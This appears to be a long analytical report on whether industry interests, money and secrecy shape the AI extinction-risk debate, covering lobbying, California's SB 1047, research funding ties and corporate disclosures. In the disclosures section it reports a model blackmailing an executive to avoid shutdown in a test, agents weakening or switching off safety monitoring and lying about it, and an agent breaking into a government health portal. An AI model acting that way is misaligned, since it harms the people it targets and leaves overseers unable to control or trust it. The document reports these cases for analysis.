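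Safety organisations have less money at stake than companies do, but many depend on a few donors who already believe AI is dangerous. An organisation that decided the risk was small might lose their support and have to close.

Governments have their own stakes in the dispute they are supposed to referee. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how policymakers who fear losing a race with a rival country convince themselves to remove safeguards. Governments are also customers of AI companies. In 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over what limits a company may put on military use of its models. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March.

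Leading AI companies are the hardest group to classify as winners or losers, because their interests depend on the rule being proposed. Suppose a reporting requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but half of sales for a start-up with $40 million. If the requirement drives off rivals who would have taken $100 million of the large company's profits, the large company gains $80 million overall. But suppose a six-month halt would cost it $5 billion. The company could then sensibly support the reporting requirement and oppose the halt, whatever it believed about the danger.

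### Did the companies follow the tobacco industry?

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might one day use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to avoid regulation. He found only hints of this at the time, and a survey of 45 projects to build general AI had found just two that dismissed the danger. But he thought a campaign to spread such doubt could work even better than the tobacco industry's had.

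AI companies could easily have cast doubt on the idea that AI is dangerous. The people who know most about AI also build it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had been the ones to study cancer. Many academics were already sincere sceptics, because their field had lost funding after earlier promises failed and they disliked anything that sounded like hype. Companies could quote these academics instead of inventing doubts of their own. The question would also stay open for a long time, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent system is catastrophic.

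Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error. ABC News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science council, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Companies have also spent heavily to influence politicians. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a jump in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

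But the heads of the leading developers mostly didn't deny the danger. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Baum had allowed for this too, writing that companies might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. This makes his forecast hard to test, because both denial and alarm would have fitted it.

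### Do companies play up the danger?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives talk about future catastrophe. He points out that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were working on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems, and talk of extinction made these problems look small and gave the impression that only the companies could control what they had built. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models that March, but that none of them kept to it.

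Kayser-Bril has no equivalent of the tobacco documents and infers the strategy from the timing and from who benefited. The timing doesn't fit very well either. The European Union's AI Act, which he says the companies feared, gained extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models after the alarm of 2023. The original proposal had no such duties. If the companies meant to escape the law by talking about catastrophe, the strategy partly backfired.

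The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich their shareholders.

A company could also believe the warnings and think that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every developer carries on, 9.5% if one stops and 2% if all of them stop. Suppose also that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 and that stopping would mean a loss of 20. Stopping alone avoids an average loss of only 5, which is less than the 20 lost by stopping, while a rule that stops everyone avoids an average loss of 80. So the company might keep building while it campaigns for a rule. But a cynical company would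 say the same thing, and every developer can tell itself that its own share of the risk is too small to matter.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use genuine safety techniques to steer governments away from binding law. Their best example is evaluations, the tests that check what a model can do. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model passes a certain capability level. But they also describe the science as too young to write into law. Anthropic, for instance, called its immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The need for more research then becomes a reason to keep relying on the companies' own policies.

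Yew and Judge's argument is about who gains from saying that the science of evaluation is too young for detailed rules. The science may be that young, and they don't say that the techniques fail or that the companies are insincere. Their argument also doesn't address whether AI is dangerous.

### Do the companies want rules that favour them?

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". It adds that AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

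Many people suspected regulatory capture when the warnings grew louder in 2026. After Axios wrote in December that Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) replied that they might just want to "cement their market position". Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call the proposed slowdown a cartel and suggest that the companies' enormous spending could be the real reason for it. This explanation is at least coherent, because each developer spends partly to keep up with the others, and an agreement to slow down together would save them all money without any of them falling behind.

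*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, although they have used existing rules to their advantage. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI dockets and found little sign that businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

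That finding rules out only one route to regulatory capture. The study counted citations in public comments, not what agencies did in response or what lobbyists said in meetings. A company with good access to officials may be able to influence them without citing research.

Even conclusive proof of regulatory capture would only be an argument about who should write the rules. Noah (2026) accepts this in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks Trump is wrong to say no regulation is needed, but also that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

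### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. What she describes resembles industrial distraction, in which a company draws attention away from a problem by promoting true findings about something else.

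Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, and find several of its steps unsupported. For example, critics say that such talk attracts investment. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. More money for AI needn't mean less work on present harms either. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and that is a reason to check the paper's argument carefully. It holds up fairly well as a criticism of the evidence, though it doesn't show that distraction never happens.

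Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They showed some of their 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, then asked everyone about various risks. People who had read the items thought AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but they were not consistently less concerned about present harms. In one of the three experiments, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance that did not recur in the next, larger experiment. In another experiment, the items slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause present harms.

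The strong version of the charge, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present, looks wrong. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Legislatures have limited time, and a committee that spends a year on extinction may have none left for surveillance. Critics such as Kayser-Bril worry mostly about this competition for legislators' time, which nobody has tested well.

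### Warnings that came before the money

Warnings about dangerous AI are much older than AI companies, so the companies did not invent the danger as marketing. In 1965, when nobody was selling a machine that could design better machines, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to show them how to control it.

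Some executives also warned about AI before their companies existed. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was already a technology investor, but he had no AI lab to promote. An early statement like this is evidence against the idea that he adopted the belief to sell a product, but it doesn't explain why he repeats it now or why he says it more forcefully in some months than in others.

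Other people have left jobs or risked money to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, as Swoboda and colleagues recount. He was 75 and already well off, so the sacrifice was modest. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI let departing employees keep their shares after the agreements became public, but he could not have known that it would. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and called for a pause.

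A sacrifice is good evidence that someone means what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right, since people have also given up a lot for mistaken beliefs. We can also infer little from it about colleagues who stay.

Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. In the same month, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". Delaying a share sale is costly when investors are eager to buy, but the Associated Press described the market as jittery, so waiting may have been prudent.

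### What companies did when there was a bill to vote on

Positions on particular bills are more revealing than speeches, because a bill can impose costs on companies. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noting that it didn't require anyone to get permission before training a model.

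OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047. A year earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency to license powerful models, which would have been much stricter. In its letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle questions of national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. The company did not call the danger imaginary, and it listed federal measures that it supported, such as a bill to back the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by voluntary agreement. Former employees replied that OpenAI claimed to be already doing most of what SB 1047 required.

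Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In its earlier letter, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as written and proposed substantial changes, many of which the legislature adopted. One of these changes meant the state could no longer sue a developer over poor safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic (2024) then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain of this. Google and Meta also raised concerns, according to ThePrint. Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, supported the bill. The governor vetoed it.

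California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, is similar. Meanwhile, some members of Congress wanted federal law to override such laws. The House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

| | Public view of extinction risk | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal pre-emption in 2025 |
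| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Serious | Leaned in favour once amended | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| OpenAI | Serious | Opposed | Wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead | Asked for relief from state laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Dismissive | Opposed | Critical | In favour |

An Anthropic co-founder criticised an early version of the RAISE Act as too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final version, which the governor had brought closer to California's law.

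The fight over SB 1047 is evidence against the simplest capture theory, that large AI companies support safety regulation because it benefits them. Opponents of the bill said it would entrench the largest companies, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that only big firms had the lawyers to cope with it. Yet OpenAI, one of the companies it would supposedly have entrenched, tried to stop it. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* asks whether those opponents would now take the claim back. It also proposes testing OpenAI's argument by asking whether the company would support an identical federal bill.

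A subtler theory, that companies welcome regulation in general but resist whatever would bind them, does better. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that the industry had persuaded the government to regulate in step with the industry's own experts, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, which would have imposed a real obligation. OpenAI's record in 2024 and 2025 fits this theory well. Anthropic's fits partly. It backed two laws and opposed pre-emption, but SB 53, which it endorsed, mostly required it to do what it already did and committed its rivals to the same work.

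Public Citizen, a consumer group, made the same complaint about a later letter in which dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments to fund defences against AI cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes the group's argument that a threat serious enough for urgent government action is serious enough for binding rules. The argument is right that companies should be consistent, but it applies less well to any that had supported such rules.

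### When circumstances changed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a distinctive promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It said that the world would not be safer if it stopped while others pressed ahead, but did not say that the danger had shrunk.

In the earlier example, a company that expects one developer's pause to cut the risk by only half a percentage point will refuse to stop alone, so Anthropic could have withdrawn its promise without changing its beliefs. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and could have made the same argument then. The biggest changes since then were that dangerous capabilities were closer and a pause would cost far more. Anthropic made the promise when nobody expected to have to keep it soon, and withdrew it as keeping it became more expensive.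 The interest reading predicts this, even if everyone involved was sincere.

That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together, and Altman and Musk later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A collective slowdown is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise, but it is also the option that protects the company's market position. The dispute with the Defense Department is better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large loss, though it concerned military uses, not extinction.

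President Trump's statements changed too. In September he called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax, even though a federal agency was already testing some companies' models. In October he announced an AI task force. Reuters reported in early November, around the time of the midterm elections, that he didn't "mind guardrails" if they left the United States ahead of China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any robust regulation.

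An outsider can't tell from this whether evidence or politics moved him, because both changed at the same time. Voters had become more worried about AI, and the same months brought new reports of AI agents breaking into websites. His words also changed more than his policy did. A government that fears losing a race has a reason to sound concerned at home while avoiding commitments abroad.

### A theory of interests has to say who will warn

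Someone determined to explain everything by interests can say a company is protecting its sales if it denies the danger, and advertising or shutting out rivals if it warns of it. Because interests could explain either statement, the one the company actually makes is not evidence that interests are behind it.

If a theory makes a definite prediction, the outcome can count for or against it. Suppose someone who believes in capture would have given OpenAI a 90% chance of supporting SB 1047, and someone who thinks the company's warnings are sincere would have given it 60%. OpenAI opposed the bill, which had a 10% chance on the capture theory and a 40% chance on the other, so the odds in favour of capture should fall to a quarter of what they were. The believer in capture can reply that companies only want rules they help to write. That may be true, but OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 isn't evidence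 for this explanation if nobody proposed it until afterwards.

Knowing who gains and who loses allows some predictions. Chipmakers and investors in many start-ups gain little from alarm, so we would expect them to play down the danger and oppose rules, and mostly they do. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. We would expect leading developers to support rules that cost them little or that bind everyone equally, and to resist liability and outside vetoes. Most of what they did in California fits this prediction.

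Stakes predict the behavior of individual leading developers much less well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, and both need enormous amounts of capital. Yet they disagreed over SB 1047 and pre-emption, and *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) describes Anthropic and donors linked to OpenAI funding opposite sides of the same election. Anthropic may have a more cautious brand to protect, but it chose that brand, most likely because of its founders' beliefs about the danger.

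Both companies now say they want binding federal rules. A bill that let an independent body block a release would burden each of them more than SB 53 did, without favouring either. If interests alone drive their positions, both should oppose it, probably by objecting to the details.

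## Has industry money or secrecy distorted the evidence on AI risk?

AI companies produce much of the evidence that lawmakers need when they vote on AI bills. They run many of the tests on the most capable models, employ many of the people who understand those models, and pay for research elsewhere. Their ties to researchers are widespread, so they have the means to distort the evidence. But they may never use those means, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether industry money changes what researchers conclude about AI risk.

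### Ways to distort evidence without lying

Company researchers usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that this lets a technology company publish the studies that favor its product and withhold the rest.

A company can also choose how strict a statistical test is. In one study, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit to users' wellbeing as real if its p-value was below 0.1. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least that large if there is no effect.) Meta and outside academics used a stricter standard in their study of the 2020 US election, correcting for the number of outcomes tested. They found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who had left the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so they didn't count the effect as significant, although it would have met the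 standard Meta had used for the benefit. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but doing it only for harms makes a product look better than it is.

AI developers can make a similar choice when they test models. Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good but chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Here the practice exaggerates a model's capabilities, but a developer that published only the best of many safety test results would understate the danger in the same way.

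*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Both began to pay for more academic research when public opinion turned against them and regulation became more likely. According to leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and, on some topics, to consult its policy and public relations staff. But Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, whereas lawsuits exposed files that showed what the tobacco companies intended. They argue that dependence on a company's money can change research even if nobody intends it to, as industrial selection also can.

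### How common are the ties?

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of 33 who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The funding of another 16 was unknown, so the true share could be from 39% to 71%. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the figure rose to 32 of 33. This second figure is less worrying than it looks, because an internship ten years ago is a much weaker tie than a current grant.

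The most careful study of undisclosed industry ties covers social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with staff at Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years that the journals ask about. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers showed any industry tie in their text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

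The figure for papers partly reflects team size, because a paper counts if even one author has a tie. Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but if they had formed teams of four at random, 61% of the papers would have had at least one author with a tie. The gap between actual and disclosed ties is harder to dismiss. About a third of the academic editors, who help decide what gets published, also had ties, and none of the papers mentioned this.

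These figures are only a rough guide to AI. Some of the companies are the same, but AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and online, and many list a company as their employer, so the tie is obvious. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on how computers process language. About 28% had an author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The field's main organisation did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so readers could see an author's employer but not necessarily their shares, consulting work or past grants.

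Undisclosed ties also occur in writing about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an article that called for more evidence before governments commit to strict regulation. Five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, and one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article's argument may still be right, but the five should have told readers about their ties.

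Researchers with industry ties tend to study different topics from those without them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with ties were especially common in research on users who share misinformation and uncommon in research on how platforms work. They can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' priorities or supported researchers whose priorities already suited them.

In AI the pattern is different. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. It found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, and pay less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. Alignment research is largely about how AI systems might escape human control. So if company money is distracting researchers, it is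 mainly distracting them from current harms, not from the possibility of catastrophe.

### Do the findings follow the money?

Barnes and Bero compared reviews of the same evidence on passive smoking while holding the reviews' quality constant. There seems to be no comparable study for AI risk. Bosten and Kleinberg counted industry ties but left their effect on findings to future research, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested for differences in topics, not in conclusions.

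Medicine offers an example of such a test. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. When industry was the only funder, 92% of the trials favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% when it shared the cost with others. Even this difference doesn't prove distortion, because companies might choose to be the only funder of trials they are confident will succeed.

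The belief that AI is dangerous can help or hurt a leading developer, whereas every cigarette company wanted reviewers to conclude that smoke was harmless. Anyone repeating Barnes and Bero's study for AI would therefore also have to decide in advance which findings suit which company.

The closest thing to a test is a comparison of how much developers and outsiders report. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They rated the detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

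This comparison is weaker evidence against companies than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for each of the seven subjects, so a study of bias was unlikely to score zero on bias, while a company's report scored zero on every subject it left out. Non-profit developers also gave no more detail than companies when they released models (both averaged 0.56), so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation.

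The interviews are better evidence that interests matter. One person at a for-profit developer said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" over the environment and so report nothing. Another said they now played down bias because of the political climate. But Reuel and colleagues didn't check whether the published results were accurate, and they left out the kinds of tests most relevant to catastrophe, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

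Company-funded and independent studies of AI coding tools have reached different conclusions. In an experiment by GitHub and Microsoft researchers, programmers using GitHub's Copilot finished a task about 56% faster. METR, the non-profit evaluator, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of this research, calls GitHub's experiments rigorous but relies on independent studies where it can. Funding may not explain the difference, because GitHub's participants wrote a small program from scratch, while METR's worked on large projects they already knew well, where an assistant had less to add.

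Researchers have measured bias more directly in what AI systems tell their users. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers than we would expect from how they treated the other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to every other company, xAI's models scored 0.15.

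Finke and Casper can't tell whether the developers intended this. The stories covered corporate controversies, such as a billing dispute or alleged misuse of data, not whether AI is dangerous in general. But many people now use these systems to look things up, and a small bias that reaches hundreds of millions of people could matter more than a few slanted papers.

### Counting influence in news reports and public comments

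Other researchers have tried to document industry's influence on regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

This shows that a wide range of tactics exists, but not how common capture is, which Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure. They took 25 of the articles from a collection that members of their group had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around three international AI summits. The two sets gave very different results.

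| Found in the article | 25 articles the group had collected | 75 Reuters articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| The argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| No capture at all | 0% | 15% |

Lobbying was about 13 times as common in the first set, so the answer depends heavily on where the articles come from. Even a perfect sample of news would be skewed, because journalists report controversial meetings but not the many times officials ignore lobbyists.

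The categories are also broad. They include companies breaking copyright law, which doesn't mean that a regulator is serving them, and complaints about unfair rules, some of which may be justified. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35.

Tran and colleagues' study of public comments, discussed earlier, had better data on a narrower question. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and only individuals included fewer than businesses.

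The figure for trade associations is a reason for caution, because these groups often represent the same businesses. A company can send its own short comment and leave the legal and technical argument to its association. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Peer review is slow and AI moves fast, so the research was not necessarily bad, but regulators had less help in checking it.

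### What secrecy could be hiding

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or saying that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave the company the power to take them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce the ban.

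Such agreements can mislead the public even if nobody says anything false. Suppose ten employees leave a company satisfied, ten leave worried, and all twenty have signed one. The public may hear ten favourable accounts and no unfavourable ones.

Now that the ban on criticism has ended, former employees can say in general terms what troubled them, though confidentiality agreements still prevent them from publishing internal test results. Those who left OpenAI have complained mostly about rushed testing and about safety teams that didn't get the resources they were promised, not about a secret experiment that proved the models far more dangerous than the company admitted. This is mild evidence that there was no such experiment.

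AI companies have had several disputes with their researchers over what to publish. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper overlooked relevant research. Gebru objected and lost her job, which Google described as a resignation. The paper appeared the next year and became one of the best known in its field. In December 2025 Wired reported that an economist had left OpenAI because he thought its research on jobs was turning into advocacy, and that the company had become reluctant to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI denied this.

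The documents that most resemble the tobacco papers come from Meta and concern social media and virtual reality. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how four employees gave the US Congress files that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had told researchers not to collect certain data. Meta replied that if anyone had deleted data, it was to protect children's privacy. In November 2025, school districts suing Meta alleged in a court filing that the company had stopped a study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

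Court cases have revealed less about what AI companies know about the dangers of their models. The best-known exhibits come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This matches what he was saying in public at the time, which counts against the idea that the warnings were only for show. In a 2017 diary entry, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked what would bring him $1 billion. Together the exhibits suggest that OpenAI's founders had both fears and financial ambitions, but they concern who should control the company and don't contain hidden safety results.

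The government's investigations may reveal more. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. So far the public has learned little beyond what the agency is asking about. Companies hand over such documents in confidence, and the documents usually stay secret unless the agency brings a case.

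### When companies publish bad news about themselves

AI companies regularly publish results that make their products look dangerous, whereas tobacco companies did not publicize their own cancer research. In June 2025 Anthropic described a test that gave a model information showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, the same rate as the worst of its competitors' models. Anthropic released the code so that others could repeat the test.

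OpenAI has also disclosed failures outside the laboratory. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Four days later it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

These disclosures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies simply suppress bad news. Some critics reply that frightening stories make the products look powerful. That may be why a company would publish a dramatic experiment, but it poorly explains why OpenAI admitted that an agent had switched off its monitoring and then lied about it, since the admission mostly makes the company look careless.

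The disclosures can't show how much remains hidden, though. If OpenAI published nine in ten of the incidents it knew about, the total by mid-October was about 21, but if it published one in ten, the total was 190. The company also controls when it discloses them. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian government health portal, and according to Information Age the government didn't hear about it until September. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the state, which will publish only anonymised summaries. The outside assessors who now work inside some companies are better placed to find out what is missing.

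### Money from people who are worried about AI

Foundations that worry about AI can distort evidence in the same ways. The largest has long been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Like a drug company choosing among cardiologists, it can choose to fund honest researchers who already share its outlook. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected that the safety community was prejudiced against research from traditional academia. If funders share that prejudice, people who might disagree with them will find it harder to get grants.

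Open Philanthropy also had close ties to industry. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife provides most of the foundation's money, was an early investor in the company. Some of the research these donors fund is therefore hard to classify as either "industry" or "independent".

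Critics of the industry also have donors. The laboratory that led Birhane and colleagues' study of news articles discloses funding from the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group, among others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that a research centre to which two of them belong has received money from Microsoft. Google once dismissed research by a campaign group because Oracle, a Google competitor, had funded it. Google's critics make the same argument about research that Google funds.

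As with industry money, no study seems to compare the conclusions of safety-funded and other research while holding quality constant. The examples are mixed. The 2023 forecasting study, which Open Philanthropy paid for, reported that the sceptics had hardly changed their views. RAND, a research organisation, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That October it published a preliminary report warning that chatbots might help people plan biological attacks. Three months later it published a controlled comparison, although the result was unwelcome for a donor worried about AI risk. As far as the researchers could tell, teams with a chatbot produced plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result tells us little about the danger today.

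## What research is worth doing under each reading?

If people disagree because some of them are mistaken, studies like RAND's experiment on chatbots and biological attacks are useful. It addressed a question that both sides cared about, and its results could have supported either side. If interests drive the dispute, another experiment like it will do less to resolve the disagreement. Researchers might then do more good by obtaining evidence that companies keep private, or by making precautions less burdensome so that fewer people have a reason to oppose them.

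### Results that could change a decision

Participants' answers in the 2023 collaboration implied that even a fairly good crux would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%. A test can still be worth running if its result would change what someone does.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and would support a costly precaution only above 20%. Researchers then show a model deceiving its developers in an artificial test. If that result is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the sceptic should move to about 2% and keep opposing the precaution. If it is 50 times as likely, the sceptic should move to about 34%, which is above the threshold.

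Most demonstrations of dangerous behaviour are probably closer to the weaker result, because sceptics expect models to misbehave in scenarios that invite it. A sceptic can accept that Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive and still think this reveals little about ordinary use. The demonstration would be more convincing if sceptics had helped to design it and written down beforehand which result would surprise them. Recorded predictions also make it harder for either side to claim afterwards that it expected the result.

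People also need to agree on what they are measuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI has started to speed up its own development, a question on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have been surprising. On one index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone but 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models. Unless people choose the measure in advance, each side can quote the figure it prefers, which is how Sarewitz thought research could prolong a dispute.

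### Have sceptics changed their minds?

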